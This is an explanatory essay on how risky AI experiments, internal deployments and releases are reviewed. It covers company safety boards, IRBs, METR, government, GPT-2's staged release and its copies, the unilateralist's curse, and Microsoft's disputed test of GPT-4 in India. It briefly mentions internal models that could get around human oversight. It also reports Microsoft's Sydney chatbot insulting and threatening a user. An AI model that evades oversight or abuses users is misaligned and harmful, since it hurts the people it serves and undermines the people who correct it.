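# Institutional review of risky AI experiments and releases

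## What is reviewed, who reviews it and with what power

Institutional review is the examination of a risky project by people other than those who want to carry it out. Medical researchers have worked under it for half a century, but developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models about as capable as the most advanced of their time) mostly have not. Often no outside body has authority over a developer's decision to run a dangerous test or release a new model.

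After Anthropic withheld its model Mythos because of cybersecurity risks, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the public's safety depends on the discretion of the few executives who happen to run AI companies. The objection applies even when executives choose caution, as Anthropic's did. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a list of safety steps and met President Trump. The steps are voluntary, and the document signalled no government regulation for now, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

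### Experiment, internal deployment, release

Reviewers can examine an experiment, an internal deployment or a release. An experiment here means any training run, evaluation or field trial that could cause harm while it is under way. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, and a release gives people outside the company access to the model. The same model can be fairly safe at one of these stages and dangerous at another.

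Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In the first week, its staff switch off the model's refusals and measure how far it can get into a mock network. The main risk is a forgotten connection between that network and the internet. Two months later, the company gives the model to 800 of its own engineers, with permission to change the company's code. The model could then insert a flaw into that code, or an employee could use it to attack a bank. In the sixth month, the company sells access to the public, and some of the few million users will look for a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Training the model to refuse harmful requests helps a good deal at this stage, but it does nothing about the forgotten connection in the first week, when refusals are switched off.

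Most rules apply only once a model is released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this to product regulation, where a risk begins when a product reaches the market. They point out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to launch training runs or rewrite experimental code, which no customer's chatbot can do. Outsiders can learn about a released model from user reports, press coverage and independent research, but for an internal model they depend on what the company chooses to tell them.

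A year earlier, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had argued that the most advanced systems will always be used first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. It found that governance of this internal use "appears absent". It also conceded that very little was publicly known about how companies used their own systems, so its argument rested largely on companies' incentives to automate their own AI research, which would put them further ahead, and to keep quiet about it. Companies have since covered internal use in their policies, but only to a limited extent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers released models and, only "in some cases", models in internal use. For internal use, the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

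Experiments are even harder to bring under review, because they happen before anyone knows exactly what the model can do. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from the evaluation group METR, points out that a test just before release cannot catch a model that misbehaves during training. Society already requires strict security from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, long before any product reaches a customer. OpenAI has moved towards the same view. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the growing risks of the company's own development and testing to an incident that summer involving another company, Hugging Face.

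OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, is based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the company defines in advance. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whatever the company plans to do with it. This requirement is circular, as all such policies are to some degree, because the company learns that a model is Critical by running experiments that the safeguards should cover.

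Reviews of internal systems are also harder to time, because there is no release date before which a reviewer can insist on seeing the model. Kwon and Casper note that staff continuously retrain these systems and connect them to others, so an assessment made in March may be out of date by May.

### Four kinds of reviewer

Binding review can stop a project, while advisory review produces an opinion that the applicant may ignore. Much of what companies and officials describe as AI oversight is advisory, which people can easily miss when the reviewer has an impressive name.

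| Reviewer | Who appoints it | What it sees | Power | When it acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company safety group and board | The company or its parent body | Potentially everything | Group advisory, board binding | Before and during |
| University ethics committee | The university, or an outside committee it relies on | The research plan, consent forms, reports of harm | Binding | Before, then at intervals |
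| External evaluator | Independent, but the company lets it in or hires it | What the company agrees to show | Advisory | Before or after, by agreement |
| Government | The state | What the law compels or the company volunteers | Binding where a law gives the power | Before by agreement, otherwise mostly after |

OpenAI, for example, reviews model releases at several levels. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reads the reports on a model, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. Above the leadership, a Safety and Security Committee has binding power, at least on paper. Under the terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, which Delaware News (2025) published, the committee belongs to the nonprofit parent and can halt a release even where the company's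 own thresholds would allow it.

That committee's independence is open to doubt. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that at the time of the restructuring, the boards of the nonprofit and the business were identical except for one person, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, who leads the committee. The company also writes the thresholds, and by August 2026 it was preparing another version of them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Still, insiders learn of trouble first and can act at any stage, and sometimes they do so even when it delays their own work. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) on hold after that, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for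 two weeks* (2026).

A company can also appoint outsiders and promise to follow their decisions. Meta did so with its Oversight Board, whose decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram are binding. Google's attempt at an outside advisory council on AI met heavy resistance over its members. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) gives both examples and treats whether decisions should bind as one of the main choices a company has to make.

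University ethics committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, have the clearest power of the four. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), an IRB has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. No member may help to review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and it can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has refused. OpenAI's leadership, by contrast, can reject its safety group's recommendation whether the group is for or against going ahead.

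An IRB has this power only within a narrow remit. It protects the people who take part in a study, and only in research that the rules cover, chiefly work with federal backing. The rules also tell it not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board reviewing a trial of a highly persuasive chatbot therefore weighs the harm to the volunteers and their privacy, but not what a political campaign might later do with the results. A test that involves a model and a computer network but no human subjects falls outside IRB review.

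External evaluators come closer to examining the risks that matter for frontier models, but they have no power to refuse approval. The best-known is METR, a nonprofit funded by donations that accepts no money from AI companies but uses free access to their models. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the reasoning that the models write out as they work. METR reviewed the companies' internal use of AI as a whole and intends to repeat the exercise periodically, which partly solves the problem of timing. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact their own information or withdraw without a public announcement. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its judgement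 calls.

To METR's credit, it is candid about the weakness of this type of review. An evaluator that offends a company may not be given access next time. OpenAI's governance framework provides only that the company "may" seek the views of outside experts. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies that signed the September document have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. That would make outside review more regular, but each company would still choose its reviewer. Outside review also has a scientific limit. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the setting of the test.

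Only a government can bind a company that does not consent, but it has difficulty finding out what there is to review. When OpenAI slowed work on its model Astra in August 2026, a White House official said that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The US government's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through voluntary agreements with developers. Kwon and Casper write that oversight requires information that only oversight could compel companies to disclose. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit detailed trial plans before they test a drug. Under the new AI statutes, regulators mostly receive summaries and incident reports.

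More government review would not necessarily be better review. Hatheway, who wants independent oversight, was unimpressed by a plan to have intelligence officials vet models through a process designed with the industry, since a review without consequences changes nothing. By Hatheway's account, private owners also hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and most of the researchers able to evaluate a frontier model work for the companies that build them. This concentration strengthens the case for outside reviewers, but it is also the main reason they are hard to find.

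### Where review came from

Review of research on people developed in response to abuse. After the Second World War, the judges and prosecutors at Nuremberg needed a standard for judging doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and the resulting Nuremberg code became the model for many later codes. In the United States, Congress passed the National Research Act in July 1974, after publicity about the cruel treatment of some medical research subjects. The act created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, whose main statement of principle was *The Belmont Report* (1979). The report rests on three principles: respect for persons, which in most cases means voluntary and informed participation; beneficence, the duty to avoid harm and to weigh risks against benefits; and justice in who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. The commission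 also distinguished research, which aims at general knowledge, from medical practice, which aims to help a particular patient. The general rule in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report* is that an activity with any element of research should be reviewed. The federal rules for IRBs still refer officials to the Belmont principles for judging what counts as covered research.

Biologists set up review before anyone had been hurt. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that bacteria carrying this "recombinant" DNA might spread disease. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.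 They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile work might never happen. Two of the signers, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had done the experiments that prompted the concern. The letter also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to appoint a committee and draw up guidelines. Despite protests, scientists observed the moratorium universally, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the experiments under strict rules. The NIH guidelines, issued in July 1976, matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks and showers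 on the way out. For some work they also required weakened bacteria, of which about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. The National Library of Medicine sees the episode as a brief delay that earned public trust, but it can also be read as a delay that turned out to be unnecessary. Paul Berg, who had led the effort, was unsure. In a 1977 interview quoted in Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine, he said it had been the right thing to do at the time but would not say whether he would do it again.

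Both histories suggest four questions to ask when an AI developer faces such a decision. The first is who can refuse permission. An IRB could, while the signers of the 1974 letter could only ask others to hold back. The second is what evidence the decision rests on, and whether anyone besides the applicant has seen it. The third is whether the decision can be reversed. Scientists could lift a moratorium within months, but nobody could have recalled a dangerous microbe once it had spread. The fourth is whether someone else could do the same thing anyway. In 1974 other laboratories had the technique and held back. Once the guidelines existed, the NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke them, and because it paid for the vast majority of the work, Congress never had to pass a law. AI companies own their computers and do not depend on a public agency for their research budgets, so a public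 funder could not enforce guidelines on them in the same way.

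## GPT-2 in 2019, and why one actor's release can undo the restraint of others

In February 2019 OpenAI, then still a nonprofit research laboratory, published a description of GPT-2, a language model that produces text by predicting one word after another, but kept the full version to itself. It acted alone, whereas the biologists of 1974 had asked every laboratory to hold back. AI researchers usually shared both the description and the model.

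### What OpenAI withheld, and for how long

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI withheld the trained model, the training code and the dataset, and released only a technical paper and a version of the model less than a tenth of the size. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment. It also expected others to copy the model, since some researchers could already rebuild it, but thought that withholding it would keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

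The rest followed in steps over nine months. Synced (2019) reported the last of them on 5 November.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Released with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A model-sharing agreement that other laboratories could reuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

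*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages so that it could learn from each small model before deciding about the next one. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the larger versions under agreements that took a lot of negotiation. A Cornell team studied how easily the model's text fooled people, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists could use the model. Researchers at the University of Oregon examined its biases, and others at the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output.

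People in the Cornell survey gave the 355-million-parameter version's text a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version's 6.72 and the full model's 6.91. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. But the Middlebury centre found that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist causes after further training on writing from each. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but the one it released in November caught only about 95% of the full model's text.

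OpenAI released the model anyway, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam, mostly by people with little technical skill, but no working code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this method could not show what a government or a sophisticated criminal group was doing in private, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The evidence therefore ruled out little beyond a wave of amateur misuse.

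OpenAI decided on each of these releases itself. Its partners could report an alarming result, which OpenAI said might change its plans, but no outsider could block a release.

### What researchers objected to

The first reaction from academics who work on language was largely negative, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* a day after the announcement. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get attention. In a tweet collected by Packt Hub, the AI researcher Mark Riedl complained that withholding the model inflated its importance and stopped anyone from checking the work. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that the policy would hurt students and academics with few resources and do little to stop malicious groups from building their own copy.

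OpenAI had described its decision as "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. The digital rights group EFF objected that security researchers who find a flaw keep it quiet only until someone has fixed it, then publish. OpenAI had given no date for publication, and there was no flaw to fix.

Delay also had drawbacks. In a case study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, Newman points out that a doctor at Imperial College London adapted GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts within 24 hours of getting it, work that could have happened months earlier. Independent researchers also find it harder to evaluate a model they don't have. This second drawback seems more serious, because it leaves the developer as the main judge of its own claim that the model is dangerous.

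OpenAI had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not continue for long without considering how people might misuse its products. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had also released a model in stages, praised the process but questioned the fanfare around it.

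GPT-2 was very limited by today's standards. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and it wandered off the subject. On familiar topics such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. It scored 71% on a standard test of working out what a pronoun refers to, while people score above 92%. The models that companies hold back in 2026 can break into computer networks. Clark's argument holds up better than the fear of fake news, because a precedent can be useful even if the model that prompted it was fairly harmless.

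### The copies

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the original. The Allen Institute, the University of Washington and Hugging Face, a company that distributes language software, had decided against releasing large models. Nobody had yet published a full-sized GPT-2, and OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but possible.

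Two student projects tested that conclusion. Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he described spending about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on a copy of the model, and announced that he would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. OpenAI contacted him almost at once. An hour's friendly conversation with three of its staff gave him plenty to think about, but he still meant to release the model. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, then persuaded him by arguing that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that by then researchers would need an established habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. Leahy did not release his model. According to the extracts in *The Hacker Learns to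 Trust*, he still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

Leahy's sacrifice turned out to be small. In an *Addendum*, he reported that his copy was much worse than the original, scoring 109 against GPT-2's 8.6 on a word prediction test where lower is better. He thought it was no more dangerous than the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download. Online commenters called his decision symbolic, and he agreed. But he believed he knew how to fix the model, and he chose not to.

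In the other project, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling rebuilt the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing time. They put it online after OpenAI's August release and before its last one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues gave two reasons in *OpenGPT-2*. They argued that if two students could do this, many others could too, so secrecy protected nobody. They also argued that language models were then the best tool for spotting text written by language models, so a public copy would help people detect such text. The team had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success. It is unclear whether a conversation like Leahy's would have changed their minds.

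The students also published their reconstruction of the dataset that OpenAI had withheld. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) describes how it was attracting new interest from people building chatbots.

Google provided free computing time for both copies, so it was one of the few outside parties that could have prevented one. Leahy recalled that whenever he ran short, he told the staff of Google's research programme, who usually gave him what he wanted without a formal application. The Brown team noted that Google's help did not imply endorsement of their views. Nothing in the students' accounts suggests that anyone at Google saw the request for computing time as a question about release.

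In their November report, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described the model and released a small version. Several groups' restraint had lasted for months, until one capable group disagreed with it.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) described this pattern before GPT-2 existed. It considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take a certain action alone, and its effects are the same whoever takes it. The paper shows that someone in the group will act too often. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a few rabbits into Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm. Many people could have brought in rabbits, and one person misjudging the result was enough to cause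 the harm.

The mathematics is short. Let V be the true value of the action. Each of N parties forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, with every error independent of the others, and acts if its estimate is above zero. When V is negative, a party acts only if its error is large enough to make a bad idea look good. Call the chance of that p. One party abstains with probability 1 − p, and all N abstain with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

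1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose an action has V = −1, and parties' errors in judging it follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A party wrongly acts when its error is greater than +1, so if only one party can act, the risk is 16%. With five parties, the chance that all abstain is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so the chance that at least one acts is 58%. With twenty, it is 97%. The action is equally bad in every case, and none of the parties is selfish, careless or biased on average.

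The chance that someone acts depends heavily on the size of the harm. At least one of five parties acts 84% of the time if V is −0.5, compared with 11% if V is −2. Nearly everyone is deterred from a plainly terrible action, so most of the mistakes concern actions on which sensible people could disagree, such as the release of GPT-2.

If each party instead has a veto, an action worth +1 goes ahead only if all five agree. If each wrongly thinks it harmful 16% of the time, at least one will block it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, sometimes out of national interest and sometimes perhaps from an honest misjudgement. Similarly, under institutional review, a developer that needs approval from all of five separate reviewers will rarely do anything harmful but will often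 fail to do something good.

The same assumptions allow a comparison of several ways for five parties to decide.

| Rule for five parties | A −1 action goes ahead | A +1 action fails to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any one can veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| One chosen party decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All share their estimates and use the average | 1% | 1% |

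Letting any member of a group act alone works as badly for harmful projects as giving every member a veto does for beneficial ones. When a project is harmful, even leaving the decision to one arbitrary member (Bostrom and colleagues suggest the tallest) is better than letting anyone act. Voting works far better than all three because a single outlying judgement can't decide the outcome.

### Talking, voting, deferring

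"The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends a general "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. The paper describes several ways to follow this principle.

The parties can pool what they know before acting. This is the best method where it works, but they may not know who the others are, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. For example, scientists who had accidentally made an airborne form of HIV could hardly ask every virologist whether to publish without spreading the information they were worried about.

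A party that cannot talk to the others can still set itself a higher threshold for acting. In an auction, the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize, which economists call the winner's curse, and a careful bidder offers less to allow for it. Similarly, a laboratory about to release something that its rivals have kept back should ask why they did. Under one set of assumptions, in which good and bad projects are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four parties should wait until its estimate of a project's value exceeds 1. The chance that somebody takes an action worth −1 then drops from about 50% to 9%, but an action worth +1 fails to happen 6% of the time.

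Or the parties can defer to the group while keeping their own opinions. They can follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go if holding one is impractical. "The Unilateralist's Curse" summarizes this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought", which closely describes Leahy's decision. The paper also cites the recombinant DNA moratorium as an example.

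Deciding who gets a vote is hard. The simplest rule is to give one to everyone able to take the action, but people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. For example, a vote among companies that can build a frontier model would leave out everyone who had decided that nobody should build one, as well as the millions of people affected by the result. National law helps only within a country, because the government most optimistic about the action can still permit it.

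### When everyone makes the same mistake

The 58% risk holds only if the five parties' errors are independent. If all five read the same flawed study and make an identical error, they act or abstain together, and the risk falls back to 16%, the same as for a single party. If half the variance of each party's error is shared, the risk is about 41%. Real developers share benchmarks, training methods and often former colleagues, so they make fewer independent judgements than there are developers.

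This weakens the curse, but it also makes voting a less effective remedy, because voting corrects errors that differ between voters but not errors they all share. If all five overrate a −1 project by a full point, each has a 50% chance of approving it. Somebody then goes ahead 97% of the time if each can act alone, and a majority vote approves the project half the time. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, treats a general bias towards optimism as a separate problem from the curse. That is a fair definition, but an institution has to deal with both problems. A panel drawn entirely from AI companies might follow its voting procedure perfectly and still be wrong because its members all underestimate the same risk, which is a good reason to include outsiders.

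GPT-2 also departed from the model in a way unrelated to errors. The formula gives the action one fixed value, whoever takes it and whenever, but releasing GPT-2 became less harmful as more groups learned to build it, because each release added less to what a spammer could already get. Gokaslan and colleagues relied on this argument, and OpenAI considered the spread of similar models when it decided on its own releases. Even if the argument is correct each time, everyone can end up worse off if each developer releases because it expects the next one to.

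### Do people really behave like this?

The formula describes people who act on their own estimate without asking what others' silence implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses a 1998 game-theory result by Feddersen and Pesendorfer to show that rational people would ask. My decision to publish a risky paper matters only if nobody else publishes it. In that case, the others probably all think it dangerous, and I should doubt my own judgement. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent whatever they believe, and silence stops being informative. The solution is to act on a favourable impression only some of the time.

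If fifteen scientists each judge correctly 75% of the time, regard both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and act on their own judgement, a harmful paper appears 99% of the time. In the rational solution, a scientist who favours publication goes ahead with a probability of only about 15%, and a harmful paper appears 43% of the time. A majority vote does much better, letting a harmful paper through about 2% of the time.

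The closest experimental evidence comes from bidding and jury games, and it is mixed. In one classic game, a buyer bids for a company whose value only the seller knows. The seller accepts any bid at or above that value, so an accepted bid suggests the company may be worth little. In an experiment analysed in *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), the rational bid was 3.00 and a buyer who ignored this inference would bid 3.56, but participants bid even more. When the researchers changed the numbers so that ignoring the inference would make bids too low, participants bid too little, which suggests that ordinary people can make the underlying mistake in both directions.

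Practice or high stakes may help. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study of US federal auctions in which firms allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. It also cites jury experiments from 2000, in which individuals adjusted their votes to a unanimity rule roughly as the theory predicts, though the theory predicted the verdicts less well. Neither the firms nor the jurors were deciding for the common good, so the studies test the reasoning behind the unilateralist's curse but don't show how large the curse is in real decisions.

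### The case for dissenters

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the most awkward objection to the principle of conformity, conceding that it is not at all clear the world would have been better off if people had followed it in the past. Much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War, though most of the officials with access to them presumably thought he should not. In the 2013 version of the paper, Bostrom and colleagues went further and admitted that the principle seemed to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they called embarrassing. They dropped Galileo from the published paper.

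They reply that people may remember the successful rebels and forget the rest, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. They also argue that past societies punished dissent so heavily that the curse may have done some good by counteracting that pressure. If the pressure has eased, at least in science, the curse is more dangerous now than it used to be. This last reply is plausible, but it makes the advice depend on whether a given field now has too much conformity or too little, which nobody has measured.

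*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that there is already too much restraint. Loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way hold people back, and a general rule of deference would hold them back further. The essay's heroes include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to the specific harm. A reader replied that Galileo and Ellsberg were poor examples, because they and their opponents wanted different things, whereas the model concerns people with the same aims who disagree about the facts. That is correct, but while it defends the model against those examples, it also limits where the model applies. AI companies compete for money and prestige, and one may release a risky product largely for those reasons rather than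 because it misjudged the common good.

Conformity can also benefit the wrong people. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues imagine mafia bosses whose cartel survives only if none of them defects, so society is better off if one does. An agreement among AI developers to defer to one another could prevent a reckless release, but it could also keep an employee from revealing that all of them were hiding the same danger.

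*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the most useful guidance on when to worry about the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. A researcher who spots a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. Society also gains from letting entrepreneurs try, even though most will fail. In both cases, institutions make use of individual error. The curse is dangerous where no such protection exists, and Armstrong lists cases with a small chance of an enormous disaster, weak regulation, or new technology. He wrote that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would combine all three.

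GPT-2 was new and no regulator had power over its release, but the chance of an enormous disaster was remote, so a mistaken release by two students would have done little harm. Letting people act alone is harder to defend when a model can attack computer systems, like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided to withhold, or when a model is open-weight, because its developer cannot recall it.

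## Microsoft's 2022 test of GPT-4 in India without safety board approval

One remedy for the unilateralist's curse is an agreement, like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI, that neither party will act until both approve. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds products on its models, so either company could release a new model to the public. In 2021 they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before release. In 2022, according to former OpenAI employees and two press investigations, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on people in India without the board's approval.

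### The joint board on paper

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit on its safety policies. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model above a threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, sometimes with help from outside evaluators. The review also covered the model's capabilities. Microsoft said the companies had used this process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

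Microsoft then carried out a second review on its own, examining the model inside the finished product, where engineers could add filters and other safeguards. Difficult questions went to a Responsible AI Council under the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

The joint board's review was meant to be binding. In its submission to the summit, OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". But Microsoft's description of the board leaves out its members, its voting rule, the thresholds and any penalty for going ahead without approval.

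A working joint veto would have been valuable. Suppose a release would be harmful, and each of two companies has an independent 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The release happens 29% of the time if either company can act alone, but only 2.6% of the time if both must agree. The real benefit would probably have been smaller, because both companies stood to gain from the same products and were likely to make the same mistakes.

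### What ran in India

Microsoft was testing a chatbot in India before GPT-4 existed. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes a spokesperson who said in February 2023 that the company had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, code-named Sydney and "based on earlier models". The dispute is therefore about whether Microsoft added GPT-4 to a test that was already running. It could have done so, because Microsoft says OpenAI shared its next model with the company in the summer of 2022.

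On 23 November 2022 a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum. She wrote that Sydney had turned rude after she compared it to a robot called Sofia. When she threatened to report it, it answered that nobody would believe her and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the messages were genuine, but they resembled what American users saw three months later. According to Semafor, another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, and the customer service representative on the forum seemed not to know what either user was talking about. The posts are good evidence that an abusive Microsoft chatbot was talking to people in India that month, but they don't show which model it ran on.

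Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, made the GPT-4 claim public in June 2024. His account, given in a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, was entirely second-hand. He said some OpenAI employees believed that the Indian version of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, contained the unreleased model. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the joint board's approval. He also said the board found out from reports of Bing behaving strangely and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

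Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. That description is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement seven months earlier that the joint board's processes dated from 2021 and had covered GPT-4, though the board may only have changed its name.

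The accusation looked weak at the time. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that it was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the story and that Microsoft denied it, but added that confidentiality agreements might explain why he and his colleagues gave so little detail.

Later reporting has mostly supported him. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal (2025) and Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker (April 2026) both reported that Microsoft had run the test without the required approval. The New Yorker investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. One named witness, Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said of the missed review, "It just was kind of completely ignored." The New Yorker passage is loosely worded, however.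 As quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, it refers to "an early version of ChatGPT", a product that OpenAI launched on an older model, GPT-3.5.

Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, also reports that Microsoft has since confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India. If this is correct, the main factual dispute is settled, and the company's first answer to the press was wrong. But Madhyamam does not quote the confirmation, so its report warrants some caution.

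Madhyamam's summary also includes the claim that OpenAI advised against the Indian test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, but this has less support. Dixit (2023), in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing, but that warning concerned the public launch of February 2023. A later retelling may well have attached it to the Indian test by mistake.

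### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to oversee the company's executives, learned of the test by accident. As the director Tasha McCauley was leaving a meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, according to the New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Windows Central describes a Wall Street Journal report that gives the same account without naming the director. The New Yorker and the Journal may have relied on the same sources.

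It is unclear how much Altman knew about the test. In an earlier post, *OpenAI #12*, thezvi wrote that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch it, but according to Madhyamam's summary, Microsoft kept it from OpenAI's leadership at the time. Somebody at OpenAI knew enough to call the test a breach, but the published accounts do not establish whether Altman had heard about it before he briefed the directors.

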